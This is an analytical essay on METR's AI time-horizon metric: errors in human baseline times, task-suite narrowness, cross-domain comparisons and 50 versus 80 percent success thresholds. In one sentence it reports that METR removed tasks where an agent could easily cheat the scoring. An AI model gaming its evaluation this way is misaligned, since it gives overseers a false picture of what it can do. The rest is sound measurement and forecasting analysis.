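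The effect of errors in human completion times also depends on how many doublings the trend covers. The time horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, at twelve hours. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but the longest tasks really took people twice as long as recorded, the true number would be about 15, and the doubling time over the whole period would be about 7 percent shorter. Over a single year with three recorded doublings, the same error would turn a doubling time of four months into one of three. AI Digest's question about growth in 2026 uses only 12 months of record-setting models, so this kind of error would affect it much more than it would affect the long-run trend.

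### Failures, slow workers and guesses

Leaving out failures makes recorded times too short if the people who failed would have needed longer than the people who succeeded. For example, suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the other two give up after five. METR would record the geometric mean of the successes, about 2 hours 27 minutes. If the two who gave up would have needed at least five hours each, the mean over all four is at least 3 hours 30 minutes, which is 43 percent longer. A model that can do this task is then credited with completing a shorter task than it did, which lowers its estimated horizon.

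This error probably grows with task length. People failed about 5 percent of their attempts on the short SWAA tasks, but nearly half on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. When many people fail a task, its recorded time reflects only the best of those who tried it. If the error does grow with task length, the true horizons have grown somewhat faster than the reported ones.

Not all failures mean that a task needs more time, though. A baseliner may lack one piece of knowledge, or may stop because the job is tedious and the reward for finishing is small. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post about comparing models with people, wrote that METR has acknowledged that its baselines were not well incentivized. Weak incentives can raise horizons if people persist but work slowly, because the recorded times are then too long, or lower them if people give up early,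 because METR is then left with only the fast finishers.

The post depends on human failures much more than METR's measure does, because its horizons are relative to human performance, while METR requires the same success rate at every task length. The figure in the post's title, over 800,000 years, illustrates how unstable such a calculation can be. The post's author agreed in the comments that the current estimates were quite sensitive to the baselines. A stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early 2026 to late 2026, which the author considered a small change.

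When only a few people attempt each task, the recorded times contain random error, too long for some tasks and too short for others depending on who happened to try them. These errors partly cancel across a suite of 228 tasks, but they also weaken the measured relation between human time and success, which makes the fitted curve flatter than it should be. As with careless failures on short tasks, the flatter curve makes the horizon too high for a model that passes most of the suite and too low for one that fails most of it. METR named noise in task lengths as a source of substantial uncertainty in its March note on modelling assumptions.

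Estimated times are noisier than measured ones. Alexander Barry, who has studied the statistics of time horizons for METR, recalled hearing that on tasks with both an estimate and measured times, only 60 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of three of the baseliners' average. This figure is second-hand and could be wrong. If it is right, and if the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 3.7.

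*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of those estimates must be wrong. An agent that could do only the easy version would get credit for an 18-hour task while failing a 10-hour one.

It isn't clear whether the estimated completion times are too long or too short on average, so it isn't known whether they raise or lower the horizon. They matter most for the newest models. Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess the times of long tasks, and these are the tasks that separate one strong model from another. In TH1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the horizons of recent models more statistically precise, but it doesn't remove an error that the estimates have in common. If experts tend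 to overestimate long tasks by half, the latest horizons will be too high and growth will look too fast, however many such tasks METR adds.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Baseliners also lack context, which METR defines as information that experienced employees use but the task description leaves out. Someone who maintains a software package can often guess the cause of a bug from similar bugs in the past, find the right file at once, and judge whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor who has never seen the code has to work all this out. METR designs its tasks to need little context so that they are fair to both people and agents. It still thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in a normal job.

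For the March 2025 paper, METR measured this effect on a small set of its own internal pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make the changes. METR also gave the work to AI agents, and their results were compatible with the horizons from the main task suite when METR used the contractors' times as the task lengths.

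A time horizon is therefore closer to the time a capable newcomer would need than to the time an established employee would need. If the same ratios applied, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would be 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's time, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would be 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes. The comparison covers few tasks at one organisation, and the ratio must be much smaller for a new project that nobody knows yet. Still, nobody has measured a larger discrepancy in the human times.

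If the ratio of newcomer time to maintainer time were the same for all tasks, it would not affect the doubling time. But there is some reason to think the ratio shrinks as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to learn a codebase before starting work. A repair that takes the maintainer 10 minutes then takes the newcomer 2 hours 10 minutes, or 13 times as long. A job that takes the maintainer 10 hours takes the newcomer 12, or only 1.2 times as long. If an AI's time horizon rises from the first task to the second, it doubles about 2.5 times in newcomer time and 5.9 times in maintainer time. In this example, the doubling time would be less than half as long if METR had timed maintainers.

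METR saw a difference in this direction when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the set of GitHub problems. That benchmark includes estimates of how long each problem should take an engineer who already knows the code. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled faster than on METR's own tasks. One possible explanation in the paper is that these estimates are especially far below a contractor's time on the easier problems. The faster doubling is weak evidence for this explanation because the two sets of problems differ in other ways, but it shows that the growth rate can depend on whose completion times are used.

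Anyone who uses the horizon to forecast when coding will be automated has to distinguish an experienced employee's time from a newcomer's. In the AI Futures Project's first model, Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of a month and a half. If that means six weeks of an experienced employee's work, the equivalent on METR's scale could be up to 18 times as long. A multiplier of 5 to 18 adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 19 months at the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The adjustment should be smaller for very long projects, because even a newcomer has time to learn the code.

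### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR holds the human times fixed when it calculates confidence intervals, and earlier reanalyses mostly did the same. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to the TH1.1 data with Bayesian statistics, and warned that holding the human times fixed made its own intervals too narrow.

On 29 November 2026, the forum user ErnestScribbler removed that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), which has public code. The analysis accounted for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts and the tasks that no baseliner completed, and included the uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the doubling time.

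Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. If the widening applies evenly to both ends on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours would become roughly 4.4 to 79 hours, a small change to an already very wide interval.

Errors shared by all tasks are more serious. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, and it moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could arise if METR's baseliners were all unusually slow or fast compared with the professionals readers have in mind. With an error of that size, Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

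The same figure helps explain why the random errors had so little effect. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of two people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. That is a large error for a single task, though only about half the size of the error in an expert's estimate if Barry's recollection is right. Over many tasks these errors largely cancel, but hiring more baseliners would not remove a bias that affects all of them.

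Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so dropping them does seem to make METR's figures too low. An increase of that size would move Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. It equals about two months of progress, which is small compared with the other uncertainties, but its direction is known. The lack of context has the opposite effect and may matter several times more, at least for readers interested in the work of experienced staff.

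The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This supports forecasters who extrapolate the growth rate, and it is expected from the algebra if most timing errors are similar across task lengths.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that could change the doubling time. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. That would be sensible, since a weak baseliner who fails a ten-hour task is paid for ten hours and provides no timing. But stronger baseliners work faster, so the times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. In that case, the third in the table above, the reported horizons of the best models would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one.

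How much shorter depends on how the baseliners' skill varies with task length, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. One way would be to compare people who attempted both easy and hard tasks, estimate each person's speed, and adjust every recorded time to that of an average baseliner. The 10 percent figure covers only the errors in the reanalysis, so until someone does this, the doubling time could be wrong by more than that.

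Bias in the human completion times doesn't matter much to a trader on a market such as Manifold's as long as METR keeps the same times, because extrapolations from earlier METR figures contain the same bias. It starts to matter when METR replaces the times or the tasks.

### Timing the newest tasks

For TH2, Kinniment and colleagues at METR collected formal baselines for only three of the new tasks, all relatively easy to verify, and paid people $200 to $350 an hour.

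The cost alone makes it hard to do many more. At those rates, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs between 8,000 and 14,000 dollars. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost about 1 to 1.7 million dollars, and if people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, half of that money would go to attempts that yield no completion time. METR would also have to find skilled people who can set aside a week for each attempt. The 2,529 hours behind the first paper would cover only 63 attempts at 40-hour tasks.

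Completion times are easier to compare when a program can check the work, because everyone who passes has done the same job. Without such a check, one person may stop after three days with something that works, while another spends two weeks making it good. But choosing tasks this way means that the formal baselines cover only the part of the new suite that is easiest to check. METR has to estimate how long people would take on the rest, and errors measured on three easily checked tasks may not be typical of the others.

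Completion times are mostly measured for short tasks and mostly estimated for long ones, which could introduce an error that grows with task length. Suppose a forecaster combines a horizon from TH1.1 at the start of a year with one from TH2 at the end, and finds a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings in the year. If the TH2 times are too long by a factor of two, one of those doublings comes from the error and the true doubling time is 5.1 months. If they are too short by the same factor, the true doubling time is 2.8 months. The forecaster can avoid this problem by using only models that METR has scored on TH2, because a constant error in the new times would not affect the doubling time. However, this leaves fewer models and a shorter period for estimating the trend.

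## What does a suite made mostly of software tasks leave out?

Even if the human timings were perfect, a time horizon would describe only the kinds of work in METR's suite. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and an agent can do every one by typing commands and editing text. The same model might have a horizon of hours on these tasks and a minute or two on other kinds of work.

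### What METR put in the suite

TH1 combined three sets of tasks.

| Set | Number of tasks | Human completion time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single decisions, code completion and mathematics |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research engineering |

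In Kwa and colleagues' examples, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person one minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. They think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a worthwhile project on its own.

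METR wrote the SWAA tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer than a minute. The early part of the trend therefore comes from models answering single questions, and the recent part from agents working through many steps. Success rates jump at the boundary between the two kinds of task. However, the trend since 2023, measured without SWAA, agrees with the longer trend, so combining the two sets of tasks probably didn't create the exponential growth.

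According to *How to game the METR plot*, the suite had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. A model that learns to do two or three more of them can therefore noticeably raise its time horizon.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 to make TH1.1. It made most of the removals and revisions because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. All the additions came from HCAST, so the suite gained long tasks without covering many new kinds of work.

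Even this change made measured growth since 2023 faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 because the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent while those of recent models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Tasks that take people the same time can vary widely in difficulty for AI, and the same ones tend to be hard for different models. In METR's original data, models' results on individual tasks still had an average correlation of 0.40 after allowing for task length. A batch of unusually easy tasks therefore has the same effect as an error in the human times, and changes the doubling time only if that effect varies with task length. The shifts in TH1.1 are consistent with the new short tasks being harder for AI than the old ones and the new long tasks being easier.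 About two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1 and the rest from the same collection, so a suite of quite different work could change the results much more.

### What the selection rules exclude

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. An HCAST task has instructions ranging from a sentence to a few paragraphs, some starting files and a scoring program. This design lets METR score well over a thousand runs per model without paying experts to read them all.

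The suite's tasks also exclude much of a software engineer's job. An engineer may have to find out what a customer wants, agree on an interface with another team, review a colleague's code, or keep a service running while its traffic changes. These are all hard to turn into a folder of files and an automatic test. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. Agents also do worse on the METR tasks that have more of these messy features.

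Most HCAST tasks also need no visual ability, because METR built the collection around text, where models were relatively strong. The models of 2025 would probably have had shorter horizons on a suite that gave more weight to visual tasks, such as checking how a web page looks.

Some exclusions put AI at a disadvantage, however, such as METR's rule against work that people could split into independent pieces. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* observes that AI systems can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. The horizon on METR's suite is therefore not an upper limit on what AI can do, even though the suite leaves out many things that AI does badly.

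### Horizons in other kinds of work

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some indication of how long people needed, then calculated the horizons that the scores implied. It used the same logistic curve with an allowance for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is zero for most free-response questions and 1/n for a question with n options. On a question with four options, c is 0.25, so the predicted success rate at the horizon is 62.5 percent instead of 50.

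Where METR had results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it estimated both the horizon h and the slope β. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon whose predicted average score matched the published one. On METR's own tasks, this method usually came within 25 percent of the original method's result and always within a factor of two.

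The shortcut is less reliable when a score is very high or very low. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes and a model scores 90 percent without guessing. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. If the slope is 0.6, the model's horizon is 2.2/0.6, or about 3.7, doublings above ten minutes, just over two hours. If the slope is 1.2, the horizon is 36 minutes. METR saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Its slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a horizon that was far too long.

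Software, mathematics contests and science questions gave broadly similar results. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in these areas, and the horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of the range, which is good evidence that its choice of tasks did not produce an unusually fast trend.

In computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. Poor tools may explain part of the gap. Of 550 failures examined on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, more than three quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate to software horizons, about two years behind.

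Self-driving improved more slowly, with a time horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR treated an hour of driving with Tesla's software, without the driver taking over, as success on an hour-long task. If drivers take over at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without a takeover is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half at t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k, so METR used that as the horizon. The data came from Tesla owners, who might use the software only where they trust it. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but had no suitable figures from Waymo.

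For a long-range forecast, differences in how fast horizons grow matter more than differences in their current length. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than software's is 5.6 doublings behind. It would reach software's present horizon in just under two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but it would take more than nine years at a doubling time of 20 months, the rate for Tesla's self-driving software.

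Some kinds of work, such as answering questions about videos, don't have a useful time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Accuracy probably falls so slowly because a question about a long video often needs no more steps than a question about a short one. METR tried another benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer, but the length of those parts didn't predict success either.

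A job's price was no better as a measure of difficulty, even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially for new benchmarks, so readers can check whether human time predicts difficulty for AI.

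The human times in METR's comparison were also much rougher than those in its own suite. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on roughly how long similar problems had taken during preparation for job interviews. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Kwa attempted 28 examples and got 24 right. Errors in these times could easily change a horizon by a factor of two, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between contest mathematics and computer use.

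### The WeirdML horizons

*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) applied METR's method to 17 unusual machine learning tasks. In one, the AI has to write a program that learns to recognise shapes from 1,000 labelled samples. Each sample contains 512 points on a plane, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise.

The benchmark's creator could not afford to time people, so four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores between 25 and 95 percent. By these estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95 percent confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8).

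The time estimates are the weak point. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing them, the creator separately estimated times for three of the tasks, and these were about a third of the models' estimates for a score of 25 percent and an eighth for 95 percent. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates brings the horizons close to METR's, which the creator thought was probably a coincidence. It also lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, because the adjustment is larger for scores that take longer to reach.

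The estimates of human time may also be partly circular. To help them judge difficulty, the four models were given programs that AI had written for each task, along with the scores. If they estimated a long time for a person because AI had struggled with the task, the estimates partly measure difficulty for AI, and the logistic curve would fit better than it should. The unadjusted times did give more consistent results than the adjusted ones, although there could be other reasons for that.

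Human time didn't fully determine how difficult tasks were for AI in WeirdML either. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator calculated it from the high scores alone than from the low ones. This may be because a short program built on a clever idea can take a person as long to write as a long program of routine code, while AI has a much larger advantage on the routine code.

WeirdML is a useful check because a different person chose the tasks and still found fast exponential growth. It doesn't extend the evidence to other kinds of work, since every task involves writing machine learning code that is scored automatically.

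### Does the narrowness matter?

A software suite has advantages for forecasting when AI will automate AI research, because much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments. AI that speeds up this research could also speed up progress in every other domain. An average over driving, nursing and programming would hide the ability that matters first. Kinniment and colleagues chose the evaluations in METR's November 2026 update for their relevance to this kind of acceleration. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, covers the focus on software and its link to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

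Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's results don't support that inference. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills mostly missing even from its cross-domain comparison.

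A narrow suite doesn't fully cover even AI research, because researchers also have to decide what is worth coding. METR argues in its cross-domain study that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires. Its November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. An AI could therefore reach a very long horizon on coding tasks while people still had to choose its projects.

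AI that can code but lacks judgement could still speed up research a lot, since people can provide the judgement. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, is consistent with this. The suite is therefore more useful for forecasting how much AI speeds up researchers than when it can replace them.

Critics' second argument concerns how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and it works best on tasks whose results a program can check. METR's selection rules favour the same tasks. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, connects the faster recent growth with a temporary expansion of this training. If so, the time horizon has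 been rising faster than models' ability at work that is harder to train on.

Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but the effect on METR's tasks was modest in 2025. ryan_greenblatt calculated in August that the doubling time had been about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024.

METR's cross-domain data don't resolve the dispute. Programs can also check answers to contest mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, so either heavy training on checkable tasks or a general improvement in ability would produce fast growth there. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where AI is about to progress, which would make growth look fast everywhere. Tesla's slower growth is weak evidence for the critics because it comes from one company's driving software rather than a general language model.

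The comparison shows that a software horizon can't be used to estimate AI's level in other domains. It doesn't show whether benchmarks overstate ability at real work by a constant factor or a growing one. To find out, METR would need to test several generations of models on work that only people can judge, and measure how long people take to do the same work. The judgement tasks in its November update are a start, but one round of results isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

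## What changes when success must reach 80 percent?

METR also publishes an 80 percent time horizon for the models it evaluates. It reads this from the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is usually about a fifth as long. A forecaster who confuses the two will be wrong by more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

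### Converting between thresholds

Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h_p = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the slope per doubling. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are 4 to 1 at 80 percent, so the 80 percent horizon is (ln 4)/β doublings below the 50 percent horizon. The average slope on METR's original suite was about 0.6, so the gap is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five.

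GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes gave a slope of 0.57. At 99 percent, the odds of success are 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by 0.57 gives 8.1 doublings between the 99 and 50 percent horizons, so the 99 percent horizon is 137/2^8.1 minutes, or about half a minute. On this curve, a model with an even chance of finishing a two-hour programming job is 99 percent reliable only on tasks about as small as completing a line of code.

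METR declines to publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. In METR's January note, Kwa estimated that each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 99 percent would fail about three of the 300, and chance could easily make that one or five. Faulty tasks would distort the results more than chance would. If 2 percent of the tasks had broken scoring, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

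Some people want METR to test for success rates well above 80 percent. In *George Adams's Shortform*, Adams proposed using many very short tasks to test for 99.9 percent success, arguing that poor robustness is limiting the economic impact of language models. Such a test would measure how often models fail at simple steps, but not how often an agent notices and fixes its mistakes during a long task, which matters just as much when a task has many steps.

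### Ord's constant failure rate

A simpler curve, proposed by Toby Ord (2025) in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives longer horizons at high success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where the 50 percent horizon h is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task.

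One would expect this if a task were a long chain of steps, any of which could ruin the attempt, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Halving the failure rate per step would then double the horizon at every success rate, which would also explain why METR's first paper found almost the same doubling time for both thresholds, 212 days at 50 percent and 213 at 80 percent.

Under Ord's model, the horizon at success rate p is ln p/ln 0.5 times the 50 percent horizon, so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18. The table compares the two curves for GPT-5.

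| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |

On tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, Ord's model instead predicts a lower success rate than the logistic curve does. It gives GPT-5 a 9 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, while the logistic curve gives it 26 percent. The mismatch suggests that the failure rate per minute is lower on long tasks than on short ones.

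GPT-5's two horizons are weak evidence for this on their own, because METR estimated the 25 minutes from a fitted curve. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could up to double recent 80 percent horizons, enough to close GPT-5's gap.

Better evidence came from Gus Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more general model, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It adds a parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Under the Weibull distribution, the 80 percent horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50 percent horizon, so GPT-5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.67. Hamilton's result persuaded Ord to give up the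 constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

A falling failure rate could mean that an agent which gets past the start of a task has understood it and will probably finish. It could also arise if each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder per minute than others, because the attempts that last longest would then be mostly at the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and the repeated runs give it some support. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60 percent of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures if a model's runs on the same task were independent and had the success rates METR's method predicts. The actual figure was 83 percent. Differences between tasks clearly matter a lot, so an agent halfway through a job has not necessarily become more dependable.

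Estimates of 99 percent horizons are very uncertain because they depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's Weibull curve and the logistic curve fit METR's data about equally well, each doing better for seven models, and they nearly agree between 20 and 80 percent success. But at 99 percent, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is one twentieth of the logistic one. If that ratio holds for GPT-5, its 99 percent horizon could be 1.5 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes, depending on the curve.

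### Have the two horizons come apart?

METR found in its first paper that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent ones. The table gives both horizons for some of the main models since then. The 80 percent figures for Grok 4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1 come from ratios that a commenter listed under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from an adjustment in METR's March note.

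| Model | Task suite | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | TH1 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | TH1 | 1 h 50 min | 15 min | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 2 h 42 min | 30 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
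| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

Before Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, every model in the table except Grok 4 had a ratio between about 4 and 5.5. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the record 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the record 80 percent horizon only doubled, from 15 minutes to 30. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, one reader thought the 80 percent plot showed rapid improvement up to o3, then a return to the earlier, slower growth. The post's author agreed that it looked like a big break in the trend, because the two horizons had previously risen together.

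Much of the break is probably noise in the 50 percent figures. Changing the task suite alone reduced Opus 4.5's ratio from 10.6 to 7.6. Its results also fit a logistic curve poorly. According to a commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, it completed only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. The same commenter noted that Grok 4 had failed oddly on tasks of two seconds, two minutes and two hours. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the two horizons apart. Removing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes shortened its 50 percent horizon but almost doubled its 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

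A stronger reason for doubt is that giving each model its own slope makes predictions worse. In METR's March note, a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the other methods tested. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon falls to about 8 hours 20 minutes and its 80 percent horizon rises to about 96 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons is then 5.2 for every model, because the slope determines it.

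The 444-billion-minute post still reports a trend towards flatter curves. The trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models (p ≈ 0.04), but for all companies together it became significant only with Opus 4.5. The all-company trend isn't a good basis for a forecast because it depends on one unusual model.

The 80 percent horizon also caught up in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If GPT-5's 80 percent horizon rose by the same 55 percent as its 50 percent horizon when METR moved to TH1.1, the 80 percent horizon would have doubled about 2.3 times in the nine months between METR's results for GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, or about once every four months. A ratio of about five between the 50 and 80 percent horizons remains a reasonable default, though the published figures for a single model may be far from it.

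### Eighty percent of which tasks?

An 80 percent success rate on tasks of a given length can mean the model's chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or its chance of completing a task of that length picked at random. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical and marginal versions and found that the 80 percent time horizons they give differ by about a factor of ten.

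Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a typical one-hour task, or odds of 4 to 1. If its odds are 20 times better on half of all one-hour tasks and 20 times worse on the other half, it completes 99 percent of the easier half and 17 percent of the harder half, or 58 percent overall. If its odds on the typical task were even, the same spread would give 95 and 5 percent, which average 50. Variation in difficulty therefore doesn't change the 50 percent horizon, but it shortens the marginal 80 percent horizon, which is calculated from the average success rate across tasks of each length. The marginal horizon is the one that matters to somebody handing over an unfamiliar task.

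For Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a typical 80 percent horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had calculated the typical horizon and so overstated what models could do. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to calculating the marginal horizon, because it fits the curve to every attempt at every task, including the hard ones. Moss accepted that METR's figure wasn't the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either.

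Barry also calculated marginal horizons with a Bayesian model and got 80 percent figures about twice METR's for recent models. Barry guessed that Moss's result was so low because Moss's analysis counted errors in experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible given how rough the estimates are. Still, two careful analyses of much the same data put the 80 percent horizon on opposite sides of METR's figure, which is a good reason not to give much weight to small changes in the horizon.

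### Which threshold makes a better target?

METR chose 50 percent as its main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate robustly, and Kwa has described the 80 percent horizon as something of an afterthought. Both horizons are read from the same fitted curve. If a model improves on long tasks it usually fails, those successes flatten the curve and can shorten its 80 percent horizon.

The 80 percent horizon is also more sensitive to broken tasks and careless mistakes. METR's fitting method penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of failure. The penalty is ln 2, or 0.7, when the predicted success rate is 50 percent, and ln 1,000, or 6.9, when it is 99.9 percent. A failure on a trivial task with that higher rate therefore counts as much as ten failures near the 50 percent horizon. Errors in human completion times also tend to lower the 80 percent horizon,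 and METR roughly estimates that correcting them would raise it by about 20 percent.

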